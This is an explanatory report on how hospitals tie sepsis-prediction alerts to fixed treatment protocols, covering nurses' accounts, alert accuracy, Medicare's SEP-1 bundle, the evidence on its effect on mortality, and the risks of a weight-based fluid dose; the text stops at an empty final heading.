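# What happens when model outputs are hardwired to rigid action protocols

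## What does it mean to tie a model's flag to fixed actions?

Hospitals, banks and public agencies use predictive models to find the few cases that need attention. The model scores each case, and the software raises a flag, a yes-or-no signal, when the score crosses a set threshold. Some organisations let the person who receives the flag decide what to do, which this report calls advisory coupling. Others use hardwired coupling, in which every flag leads to an action bundle, a fixed set of steps. Software, a protocol or staff targets link the flag to the bundle, and nobody decides whether the steps suit the case. US hospitals use both kinds of coupling in treating sepsis, a deadly complication of infection.

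*AI enters the exam room*, a February 2026 article in Scientific American, describes a case in which a flag was tied to a fixed action. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency room when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. He was still listening to the ambulance report when a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. The charge nurse, who supervises the shift, told him to take the woman to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the usual amount of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the flag, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered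 dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is one nurse's account. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case, and its spokesperson added that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its staff. Hart placed the episode only "a few years" back, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) is dated by the article's publication. An earlier Associated Press story by Perrone (2025), *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, has a different ending, in which the woman received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened. Both versions include the flag, the order, the objection and the repeated order. Neither article reports whether she had sepsis, and she may well have had it. Hart was objecting to the fluids, so his objection would have been just as good if the flag was right.

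### From data to action

*Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), defines sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection. At least 1.7 million US adults develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or leave for hospice care, according to the CDC's *About Sepsis*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. No single test is enough to diagnose sepsis, so hospitals turn to models that combine many weak signs.

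In a case like Hart's, a model turns data from the electronic record into a score, a score that reaches a set threshold raises a flag, and the flag triggers a protocol that prescribes an action. One widely used sepsis model, sold by the records company Epic, draws on age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication and past hospital use. Its second version combines these through a large collection of decision trees trained on local patients. Once the model produces a score, someone still has to have chosen the threshold at which it raises a flag.

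RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, made that choice for a related Epic product that predicts general deterioration rather than sepsis. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software analyses 31 variables and recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Scores below 30 are green, those from 30 to 59 are yellow, and those above 60 are red. A red score sends a message to the rapid response team's mobile devices. The team's clinicians go to the bedsides of patients in trouble.

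The model in such a pipeline predicts something about a particular patient, and that prediction determines whether the patient is flagged. The response to a flag follows a protocol that people chose earlier, for patients they had not yet seen. A hospital can improve the model without changing the protocol, and in Hart's case a better model might have changed nothing.

### Degrees of coupling

Hospitals leave very different amounts of room between the flag and the action. From loosest to tightest:

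- Information only. The score or flag appears, and staff do with it what they think best. At UC San Diego a sepsis model notifies the emergency nurses, who can pass the information on to physicians, as Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes.
- A prompt that somebody must answer. Staff have to respond, but the flag does not dictate the treatment. In the emergency department described in *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock*, the nurse on duty assesses a flagged patient within 10 minutes and notifies a physician, who confirms the diagnosis or does not.
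- Preselected orders. The software opens an order set, a prepared group of treatment orders, with the boxes already ticked. A clinician still signs, but dropping a step now takes an effort that accepting it does not.
- A protocol that staff must follow. The flag has the force of an order, and the person at the bedside carries it out. This was Hart's position.
- Automatic execution. The software acts by itself. Scientific American mentions systems that could adjust a patient's oxygen flow or reorder an emergency room's queue with little human input.

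A single pipeline can automate some actions and leave others open. RWJBarnabas automated the summons but left the treatment open. After the rollout, rapid response teams evaluated 37.5% of high-risk patients, up from 25.3%, so most were still not evaluated by a team despite the automatic summons.

Even a policy that requires staff to evaluate alerts, but not to treat every flagged patient, can take time away from patient care. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, bedside staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, told Scientific American that roughly half are false. In *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024*, published by the union National Nurses United, he said that following up on false alerts could take him close to an hour, because he has to call the attending physician and then both of them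 write a report. He would rather spend that time on sicker patients.

### How an advisory tool becomes binding

A tool's label does not determine how tightly its output is tied to action. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia and was sure it was wrong. According to her account in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to some risk of infection and extra cost, and the test came back negative.

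The hospital disagrees with her about the rule. It told the Journal that the protocol is recommended, not required, and that nurses face no discipline for an override unless it blatantly breaches standards of care. Both accounts may be honest. But even by the hospital's account, a nurse who doubts the alert should contact the physician, so overriding it means a phone call and an argument that she could avoid by following the protocol. If she also believes, rightly or wrongly, that a mistake will count against her, she will find the recommendation very hard to decline.

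Surveys suggest that Beebe is not alone, though they come from a union that campaigns on the issue. National Nurses United polled 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' best interest. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. In a later National Nurses United survey of more than 2,300 nurses, 40% of those whose hospitals score patients' risks said they could not modify the scores. Being unable to edit a score is a milder restriction than being unable to depart from it, so the two findings shouldn't be combined. I think these surveys are good evidence that such restrictions exist, but not of how common they are.

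Rank and habit also discourage nurses from departing from the protocol. The nurse supervising Hart's shift gave him the order, and it took a physician to reverse it. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, adds pressure through a measure called SEP-1, which scores hospitals on whether they completed the early sepsis bundle. That score gives managers a reason to discourage departures even where the software's makers did not intend to. Prescott and colleagues warn in their guideline that its conditional recommendations, including the standard fluid dose, are less likely to suit rigid performance metrics.

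### How often the flag is right

Three quantities describe a flag's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it matters most to a nurse looking at a flag.

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 5% have sepsis, and a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Of the 50 patients with sepsis, the model flags 40 and misses 10. Of the 950 without it, the model flags 95. That makes 135 flags, 40 of them right:

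Positive predictive value = 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

The model wrongly flags only a tenth of the patients without sepsis, but they outnumber the patients with sepsis 19 to 1. If sepsis were rarer, a smaller share of the flags would be correct. At a rate of 1%, the model would produce 8 correct flags and 99 wrong ones per 1,000 patients, a positive predictive value of about 7%.

Real screening produces similar numbers. Prescott and colleagues cite a comparison of 221,429 ambulance records in which the best-performing tool, a points score called NEWS2, had a sensitivity of 73.1% and a false-positive rate of 18.4%. Its positive predictive value was 6.5%, which implies that fewer than 2% of the patients had sepsis. Newer models also have low positive predictive value. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of Epic's sepsis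 model on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was between 0.82 and 0.92. The model therefore ranked patients well, but the study still found low positive predictive value and a high alert burden.

A hospital can raise the threshold to get fewer false flags, but it will then miss more sepsis. Screening tools usually set the threshold low, because a patient whose sepsis is missed may die, while a false flag takes up only a few minutes if all it triggers is a look at the patient. A false flag can do more harm when treatment follows automatically. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* found that 659 of 1,922 patients (34.3%) at a children's hospital triggered the sepsis alert on admission. The hospital had linked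 that alert to a treatment bundle that included antibiotics, fluids and oxygen.

Positive predictive value also doesn't account for Hart's problem. It measures the share of flagged patients who have the condition, but some of the 40 correctly flagged patients in the example may be exceptions for whom part of the bundle is the wrong treatment.

### Why organisations hardwire

The plainest reason to tie a flag to a fixed action is speed. A score on a screen has no effect until somebody looks at it, and busy staff may not look for hours. The RWJBarnabas programme was meant to remove that wait. After the rollout, in-hospital mortality among its high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and transfers to intensive care did not surge. After adjusting for risk, the researchers found an 18% reduction in the odds of death. Pennic treats this as proof of an effect. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence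 (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, claims only an association, which is safer because the study compared outcomes before and after the rollout, and other things in the hospitals may have changed too. The system's fixed response was to send a team that could examine the patient, not to give a dose of a drug.

Flagged patients also differ in how soon they need antibiotics. The guideline's online edition, SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), advises giving them ideally within an hour when sepsis is probable or the patient may be in septic shock. For possible sepsis without shock, it suggests rapid investigation first, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. A flag that is right 30% of the time does not by itself show which group a patient belongs to.

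The other attraction of a fixed protocol is consistency. A patient who arrives at four in the morning should get the same first steps as one who arrives at noon, and a junior nurse can start without waiting for a senior opinion. A protocol also guards against forgetting. Maranda Bradshaw, a nurse manager for emergency services at UC San Diego Health, told University of California Health that computer prompts and checkpoints help her not to "drop or misplace the plates" when she is juggling many tasks. Hospitals have few spare staff to catch what a tired colleague misses, and Perrone cites an estimate that more than 100,000 US nurses left the workforce during the COVID-19 pandemic.

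These are serious reasons, and the guideline's panel accepts them. Prescott and colleagues strongly recommend that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients for sepsis and keep standard operating procedures for treating it. They rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate for screening and very low for the standard procedures.

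## What does the US sepsis bundle require, and does following it save lives?

Since October 2015, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has collected data on how often hospitals comply with the SEP-1 bundle, and it now bases part of their payment on those compliance rates. SEP-1 involves no predictive model, and hospital staff check compliance from medical records after treatment. But the bundle's deadlines are measured in hours, so a hospital that wants a good score has a reason to let an automated flag start the bundle.

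### The clock and the steps

Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, describe how the scoring works. Each month, hospital staff review up to 20 records with diagnosis codes for sepsis. They check whether a clinician documented a suspected infection, whether the patient had at least two general signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, and whether an organ had begun to fail. If all three occurred within six hours of each other, the patient had what SEP-1 calls severe sepsis, and the clock started when the patient met the last criterion. The review is slow, and SEP-1 is now the only measure in Medicare's inpatient reporting programme that staff still extract from charts, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Release of Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures, Version 5.18* (2025).

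Suppose a nurse records a fever and a fast pulse at 9:40, a physician writes "possible pneumonia" at 10:00, and a blood test shows failing kidneys at 11:10. The clock starts at 11:10, and antibiotics are due by 14:10. If the physician had written the note at noon, the clock would have started at noon. A reviewer identifies the start time later from the record, so the clock can start without anyone at the bedside noticing.

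The bundle requires more steps for septic shock, the more dangerous stage of sepsis. A patient counts as having septic shock if blood pressure stays low after the standard fluid dose, if a first blood test shows lactate of 4.0 mmol/L or more, or if a clinician writes that septic shock is possible. Lactate can build up when tissues get too little oxygen. The table lists the steps, and its last column gives the wording of the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline from SCCM's online edition. In that column, "recommended" means a strong recommendation and "suggested" means a conditional one.

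| SEP-1 step | Who must get it | Deadline | 2026 guideline (certainty of evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lactate test | Everyone with severe sepsis | 3 hours | Suggested (low) |
| Blood cultures before antibiotics | Everyone with severe sepsis | 3 hours | Recommended (low) |
| Antibiotics | Everyone with severe sepsis | 3 hours | Recommended for probable sepsis or possible shock, suggested for possible sepsis without shock if concern persists (very low) |
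| 30 mL/kg of fluid | Patients with low blood pressure or lactate of 4.0 or more | 3 hours | Suggested (low) |
| Repeat lactate test | Patients whose first lactate was above 2.0 | 6 hours | Suggested (low) |
| Vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure | Patients in shock whose pressure stays low | 6 hours | Suggested (very low) |
| Documented re-examination of fluid status or blood flow | Patients in shock | 6 hours | A remark advises frequent reassessment |

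For a patient who weighs 80 kilograms, the fluid dose is 2.4 litres. The panel rates the evidence for every step as low or very low certainty. It still strongly recommends immediate antibiotics for shock, even though it rates the evidence for that as very low.

### Every step or no credit

A case passes only if staff completed every step that applied to the patient. CMS's *Sepsis Bundle Project (SEP)*, a specification for 2018 discharges, defines passing cases as "Patients who received ALL of the following". A reviewer can stop after finding one missed step. A patient who received everything except the repeat lactate test counts the same as a patient who received nothing.

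High reliability on single steps can still produce a modest score. Suppose five steps apply, staff complete each of them 90% of the time, and the misses are independent, so that missing one step makes missing another no more likely. The chance of completing all five is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The rate of full compliance would be 73% for patients with severe sepsis who need only three steps, the minimum, and 48% for patients in shock who need seven, the maximum. A hospital that is equally careful with everyone will therefore score worst on its sickest patients. Actual rates would be somewhat higher if misses cluster in the same patients, which they probably do, because a team that is late with one step tends to be late with the next.

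Actual scores are close to the five-step example. Rhee and colleagues put national compliance at about 60% in 2023. In the payment programme, a hospital starts to earn achievement points at 59.7%, and the benchmark is 84.4%, according to Quality Reporting Center's *FY 2026 Hospital VBP Quick Reference Guide* (2025). To reach 84.4% on five independent steps, staff would have to complete each about 97% of the time.

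A hospital's published score also does not show whether its patients got antibiotics late or missed a repeat lactate test. At the four hospitals that Rhee and colleagues examined, 255 patients received noncompliant care. The most common reason was that patients did not get the full fluid dose on time, which happened to 79 of them (31.0%). Another 50 (19.6%) did not get the repeat lactate test, and late antibiotics accounted for only 42 (16.5%).

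### From suggestion to requirement

The guideline and the measure contain the same fluid dose, but the guideline qualifies it. The panel suggests giving at least 30 mL/kg in the first three hours to patients in septic shock or with poor blood flow to their tissues because of sepsis. It adds that "consideration should be given to individual patient characteristics and context" in choosing the volume, and that clinicians should reassess patients often to avoid giving too little or too much.

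Most of these qualifications are lost in SEP-1's pass-or-fail score. The guideline only suggests 30 mL/kg, on weak evidence, but a hospital must give that volume to pass, and 29 mL/kg earns no credit. A patient's individual characteristics count only if a clinician documents a reason for a smaller volume in a form that the rules accept. SEP-1 keeps part of the advice on reassessment, since it requires a re-examination of patients in shock. But a clinician who re-examines a patient after the first litre, decides that it was enough and stops there follows the guideline's advice and still fails the measure unless the chart contains the right note.

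This rigidity is defensible because CMS needs a rule that reviewers at thousands of hospitals can apply in the same way, and "consider the individual patient" is impossible to score. A looser rule would also let a hospital excuse neglect as judgment. The case is stronger for requiring a step that nearly every patient needs than for requiring a fixed dose when the right amount varies between patients.

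### How the dose became a rule

*Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Kamath, Hammad Altaq and Abdo, 2023) describes a 2001 trial in which Emanuel Rivers and colleagues tested early goal-directed therapy. For six hours, emergency department staff gave patients fluids, blood transfusions and heart-stimulating drugs to bring pressure and oxygen readings from a large vein to fixed targets. Of the patients treated this way, 30.5% died, compared with 46.5% of those given standard care. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which three medical organisations had launched in 2002, included the approach in its first guideline in 2004.

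A quality measure based on Rivers's work followed in 2008. By October 2012, it included the current dose and its current triggers, low blood pressure or a lactate of at least 4 (National Quality Forum, *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, 2012). In 2013, New York became the first state to require its hospitals to follow sepsis protocols.

Early goal-directed therapy, the treatment that led to the bundle, did no better than usual care in three large trials published in 2014 and 2015. The trials were ProCESS in the United States, ARISE in Australia and New Zealand, and ProMISe in the United Kingdom. A 2017 analysis of their pooled patient data also found no benefit. Kamath and colleagues think usual care had probably improved by then, partly because of Rivers and the campaign. The trials compared whole packages of care, so they did not show how much fluid a patient should get first.

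CMS had adopted SEP-1 in August 2014, to start in October 2015. In response to the trials, it removed the invasive monitoring from the final version but kept the fluid dose. In 2021 the guideline's panel downgraded that dose from a recommendation to a suggestion. CMS nevertheless decided in 2023 to pay hospitals according to their SEP-1 results, which it had previously only required them to report. That October, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and five other professional organisations called for CMS to retire the measure and judge hospitals on patients' outcomes.

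The first payments under the new policy, for fiscal year 2026, depend on care that hospitals gave in 2024. Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program* (2024) lists SEP-1 in a group of safety measures that makes up 25% of a hospital's total score. The group also includes five infection measures, so if all six count equally, SEP-1 determines only about 4% of the total. Managers may care as much about their hospital's published SEP-1 rate as about the money.

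### What happened in New York

New York offers the best evidence that a sepsis mandate can save lives. Its rules, known as Rory's Regulations after a 12-year-old boy who died of sepsis, required every acute care hospital to adopt a protocol, train its staff, and report compliance and deaths. They were looser than SEP-1 on fluids. Hospitals could tailor their protocols and had six hours to give the 30 mL/kg dose.

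Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, used the state's data to test whether faster treatment saved lives. They measured how long 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals waited for the state's three-hour bundle of blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics to be completed. Each extra hour was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 1.04), where the odds are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive. Completing the bundle at six hours instead of within the first hour was associated with about 3 more deaths per 100 patients.

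For antibiotics alone, the ratio was also 1.04 per hour. For fluids, it was 1.01 among 26,978 patients who were eligible for the dose and received all of it within 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, was 0.99 to 1.02, which includes 1, meaning no effect. Since all these patients received the full dose, the finding concerns how quickly they received it and doesn't show whether a smaller dose would have worked as well.

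In one supporting analysis, each hour of delay in taking blood cultures was also associated with 4% higher odds of death. Cultures don't treat patients, so this finding is a reason for caution about the other results. Staff draw cultures just before giving antibiotics, so late cultures may simply reflect late antibiotics. Patients who are hard to diagnose may also wait longer for everything and die more often for other reasons. Seymour and colleagues calculated that, to explain their main result, a hidden factor of this kind would have to be at least twice as common among patients treated an hour later and raise the odds of death by more than 35%.

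Their data began after the mandate, so they could not show what it had changed. *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality* (Kahn, Davis and colleagues, 2019) examined the mandate's effect using records of 1,012,410 sepsis admissions to 509 hospitals between 2011 and 2015. It compared New York with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had no such rules at the time. Sepsis deaths were falling everywhere, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the mandate with a decline that would have happened anyway. The researchers instead projected each group's earlier trend forward and checked whether deaths fell further below the projection in New York than in the other states.

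Mortality fell more in New York than in the other states. Before any adjustment, 30-day hospital mortality fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states. After adjustment, New York's mortality in the last quarter of the study was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected relative to the other states, with an interval of 1.0 to 5.4 points. The estimates for all ten quarters after the mandate showed lower mortality than expected, and seven of them were statistically significant. The researchers had feared a rise in *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, but its rate among sepsis patients fell relative to the other states.

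Kahn and colleagues doubt that other states would gain as much. New York started with higher mortality and was improving more slowly, so the rules may mainly have brought poor care up to the level found elsewhere. When the researchers kept only the comparison states whose earlier trends resembled New York's, the estimated benefit was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also don't know which part of the programme helped. Earlier antibiotics, staff training and the pressure of having to report deaths are all plausible candidates. The study supports requiring hospitals to have a sepsis protocol, but it provides much less support for requiring a fixed dose of fluid within three hours, which New York did not impose.

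### What happened under SEP-1

Some studies of SEP-1 compare patients who received compliant care with patients who did not. Others compare all sepsis patients before and after October 2015, regardless of compliance. Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025) reviewed both kinds in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, but left out the New York studies because the state's fluid deadline was different. From 4,403 references, they found 17 studies that met their criteria. All were observational, meaning nobody had assigned hospitals or patients to the bundle at random, and the reviewers judged that none had a low risk of bias.

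Twelve of the 17 studies compared compliant with noncompliant care. Five found lower mortality with compliance in at least one group of patients, and seven found no association. *Effects of Compliance with the Early Management Bundle (SEP-1) on Mortality Changes* (Townsend, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) reported the most impressive result, using records that 3,241 hospitals had sent to Medicare. The researchers paired compliant and noncompliant patients whose recorded characteristics made them similarly likely to get compliant care. Among 245,740 patients, mortality was 5.7 percentage points lower with compliance (confidence interval 5.3 to 6.0).

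If compliance caused that difference, it would prevent about one death for every 18 patients. That seems like a large benefit, given that hospitals often fail the bundle over a repeat test or an incomplete fluid dose. The narrow confidence interval does not rule out bias, because a large sample reduces only chance error. The pairing could balance only what the records contained, and Rhee and colleagues point out that it did not match patients on whether they were in septic shock. In another analysis of Medicare patients, covering 252,599 people at 537 hospitals, Dierkes and colleagues found no association between a hospital's compliance and its patients' mortality at 30 or 60 days.

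The positive studies also differ on who benefits. Sloan and colleagues found better survival only among patients in septic shock. Bauer and colleagues found the reverse, with an odds ratio of 0.44 for patients without shock and 0.93, close to no difference, for patients with it. If the bundle had a strong and consistent effect, these results should be more similar.

Before-and-after studies avoid part of the problem because they include every sepsis patient, whether or not their care was compliant. Ford and colleagues found five such studies, and only one showed lower mortality. That study came from a single hospital that had started its own sepsis improvement programme at the same time, and its analysis did not account for the existing downward trend in mortality.

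Barbash and colleagues did allow for it. They studied 51,810 patients at 11 hospitals of UPMC, a health system in Pittsburgh, and compared the two years before SEP-1 with the two years after. Adherence improved but mortality did not, according to Sharma's (2021) summary of the study in *Medicare Sepsis Performance Measure Criteria Do Not Improve Outcomes*. Mortality was 0.1 percentage points higher than expected, with an interval from 0.9 points lower to 1.1 points higher. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Treatment patterns and clinical outcomes*, the researchers suggested a more flexible measure that allows clinicians discretion.

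The main weakness of Barbash's study, which he acknowledged in a statement carried by McGowan Institute for Regenerative Medicine's *Federal Policy to Reduce Sepsis Deaths Mostly Ineffective*, is that UPMC had worked on sepsis for years and may already have made the gains that SEP-1 could bring elsewhere. A broader study makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021) examined 117,510 patients at 114 US hospitals between 2013 and 2017. Lactate testing jumped when SEP-1 began, but the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which was already rising, continued on the same trend, and the combined rate of death in hospital and discharge to hospice did not change.

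Ford and colleagues rated the overall evidence as low and urged CMS to reconsider tying payment to the measure. SEP-1 could still save some lives. It started nationwide, which left researchers no unaffected US hospitals for comparison, and other changes could have hidden a small benefit. But if compliant care lowered a patient's risk of death by as much as 5.7 percentage points, and the measure had raised compliance by much, it should have had a visible effect on national mortality. The before-and-after studies do not show one.

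### Did the patients or the bundle make the difference?

Patients who get the full bundle could survive more often than other patients even if the bundle did nothing. In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have obvious sepsis and 100 have a confusing mixture of illnesses. Staff complete the bundle for 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the confusing ones. Whatever care they get, 5% of the obvious cases die and 25% of the confusing ones. About 12% of the patients who got the full bundle would then die, compared with 20% of those who didn't.

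Of the 120 patients with compliant care, 4 obvious cases and 10 confusing ones die, or 12%. Of the 80 with noncompliant care, 1 obvious case and 15 confusing ones die, or 20%. The bundle appears to save lives, although in this hypothetical example it has no effect on anyone. The complexity of the illness is a confounder because it makes the bundle harder to complete and death more likely. Researchers can correct for a confounder by comparing patients who are similar in that respect, but only if they have recorded it.

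Clinicians working with Rhee and colleagues read the charts of 590 emergency patients treated between 2019 and 2022 at four teaching hospitals in Massachusetts, Iowa and California. They used charts because billing data do not record whether a patient was too confused to describe the symptoms. Care complied with SEP-1 for 335 of the patients (56.8%).

Patients whose care did not comply with the bundle differed from the compliant group from the start. More of them had septic shock (42.0% against 31.9%), impaired mental status (36.1% against 28.1%), or a bedside procedure such as the insertion of a breathing tube (22.4% against 12.2%). More had also arrived without a history of fever or chills (53.3% against 36.1%). In hindsight, 32.9% of them were ill mainly because of something other than a bacterial infection, compared with 21.2% of the compliant group. Staff who spend the first hour treating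 a failing heart may give antibiotics late, and the patient may then die of the heart failure.

In the compliant group, 40 patients (11.9%) died in hospital, compared with 41 (16.1%) in the noncompliant group. The researchers then recalculated the odds ratio for death as they added information about the patients in stages. A ratio below 1 favours compliant care.

| What the model takes into account | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
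|---|---|---|
| No patient characteristics | 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.98 |
| Demographics and other illnesses | 0.71 | 0.42 to 1.18 |
| Plus source of infection | 0.71 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| Plus severity of illness | 0.86 | 0.50 to 1.49 |
| Plus clinical complexity | 1.08 | 0.61 to 1.91 |

The starting value is 0.60, although simple division of the counts gives about 0.71. The published figure probably reflects differences between the four hospitals, since the models gave each its own baseline. The apparent benefit shrank as the description of the patients improved, and the last adjustment used details that most earlier studies lacked. Rhee's group had earlier found the same pattern in 851 patients at seven hospitals, where the figure rose from 0.55 before adjustment to 0.74 after it. NEJM Clinician remarked in its summary of that earlier study that most bundle failures had no effect on mortality.

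Adjustment can also favour the bundle. Ford and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues of 977 patients with low blood pressure from sepsis. Of the patients whose care complied with the bundle, 35.7% died, compared with 24.8% of the others. Adjustment lowered the odds ratio for death from 1.61 to 0.72, which suggests a benefit, although the confidence interval still included no effect. The bundle probably looked harmful before adjustment because the sickest patients had received the most complete treatment. Raw comparisons can therefore make the bundle look either better or worse than it is.

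The final odds ratio in Rhee's table, 1.08, has a wide interval, from 0.61 to 1.91. If 16.1% of patients die without compliant care, an odds ratio of 0.61 would lower that to about 10%, and one of 1.91 would raise it to about 27%. The study is therefore compatible with a bundle that prevents a third of these deaths and with one that adds many. The 5.7-point reduction that Townsend and colleagues reported lies almost exactly at the favourable end of this range. Rhee and colleagues showed that the apparent advantage of compliant care can disappear once details from patients' charts are taken into account, but they did not show that the bundle has no effect.

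The researchers may also have adjusted for too much. They treated the need for a breathing tube or a central line in the emergency department as a sign of a difficult case. It can also be a result of the treatment, if a patient got worse because antibiotics came late or because too much fluid reached the lungs. The chart review could not fully separate these two explanations, and adjusting for a consequence of care removes part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

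Every bundle step can apply to patients in shock, so their results are worth considering separately. For the 214 patients in shock in this study, the odds ratio was 0.52 before adjustment and 0.53 after it (confidence interval 0.21 to 1.29). For patients without shock, it rose from 0.74 to 1.73 after adjustment (confidence interval 0.74 to 4.01). Neither result is statistically significant, and Rhee and colleagues consider their findings most relevant to patients without shock. Compliance may well help patients in shock, but the study was too small to tell.

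It also provides little evidence about antibiotics, since late antibiotics accounted for only a sixth of the failures. It mostly compared patients who got the full fluid dose, a repeat lactate test or some other step with patients who did not. All-or-nothing scoring creates this problem for researchers as well as hospitals, because a single pass or fail for the whole bundle can't distinguish a step that saves lives from one that makes no difference.

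CMS still publishes hospitals' scores on SEP-1, its measure of bundle completion, and ties payment to them. Becker's, a trade publisher that reported on the scores released in May 2026, cautioned that they can reflect a hospital's patients as much as its care. The professional societies prefer an outcome measure adjusted for patients' risk, but that would also need detailed information about patients' complexity to be fair. In August 2026 CMS adopted one outcome measure, readmission after sepsis, though the American Hospital Association notes that it will not affect payment for an additional year. CMS added no new measures to the programme that rewards SEP-1, according to McDermott+'s *CMS releases FY 2027 IPPS final rule*. That programme pays hospitals for completing the bundle in sepsis, but it already pays them partly on 30-day survival after heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia,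 as MHA's *Medicare Quality Program Reference Guide* (2026) shows.

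## Whom can the bundle's fixed fluid dose harm?

The bundle's fluid dose depends only on weight. For a patient who weighs 82 kilograms it is:

82 kg × 30 mL/kg = 2,460 mL

An adult of that size has between five and six litres of blood, so the dose adds more than 40% to that volume within three hours. A dehydrated 30-year-old with pneumonia and a 75-year-old with a weak heart and failed kidneys get the same 2,460 mL if they weigh the same. The younger patient may badly need the fluid, but the older patient's heart and kidneys may be unable to handle it.

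### How fluid helps and how it floods the lungs

*Fluids in sepsis* (McMullan and Silversides, 2026) explains that sepsis lowers blood pressure partly by slackening the veins. Veins hold about 70% of the blood. Some of that blood just fills them, while the rest stretches their walls and drives blood back to the heart. When the veins slacken, less of the blood stretches the walls, so less returns to the heart and the heart has less to pump. Intravenous fluid refills the veins and restores the stretch. The heart's chambers then fill more between beats. Up to a limit, a fuller heart contracts harder, so each beat pumps more blood and the pressure rises.

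Past that limit, more filling adds nothing to the heartbeat. The extra fluid raises the pressure in the veins behind the heart, including those that drain the lungs, and water starts to leave the capillaries, the smallest blood vessels. The revised Starling equation gives the flow of water out of a capillary:

J = K × [(Pc − Pi) − σ × (πc − πg)]

Pc is the pressure inside the capillary and Pi the pressure outside it. Proteins attract water. πc is the pull of the proteins in the blood, which holds water in, and πg is the pull of any protein that has slipped beneath the vessel's inner lining. K measures how easily water crosses the wall, and σ how well the wall holds protein back. A large infusion raises Pc. Sepsis damages the lining, which lets protein get beneath it and raises πg. Both changes increase J. In the lungs, the escaped water makes it harder for oxygen to enter the blood, a condition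 called pulmonary oedema.

A weak heart can handle less extra fluid than a healthy one. Healthy kidneys can pass surplus water as urine, but a patient on dialysis mostly has to wait for the machine to remove it. Sepsis can also weaken a heart that was healthy the week before, so some patients who tolerate fluid badly will have nothing in their charts to warn clinicians. McMullan and Silversides put the prevalence of this heart weakness in sepsis at anywhere from 10% to 70%, because researchers have not agreed on a definition.

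Two further findings in the review count against giving a large volume of fluid without checking on the patient. First, in critically ill patients with shock, the increase in the heart's output from fluid often disappears within an hour, while some of the fluid has leaked into the tissues. Second, congestion can look like dehydration. High pressure in the veins of the kidneys reduces urine output, which clinicians mistake for a sign of dehydration, so they give more fluid. In FENICE, a study of fluid use in intensive care units, half of the patients who did not respond to a first infusion were given more.

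### What the trials compared

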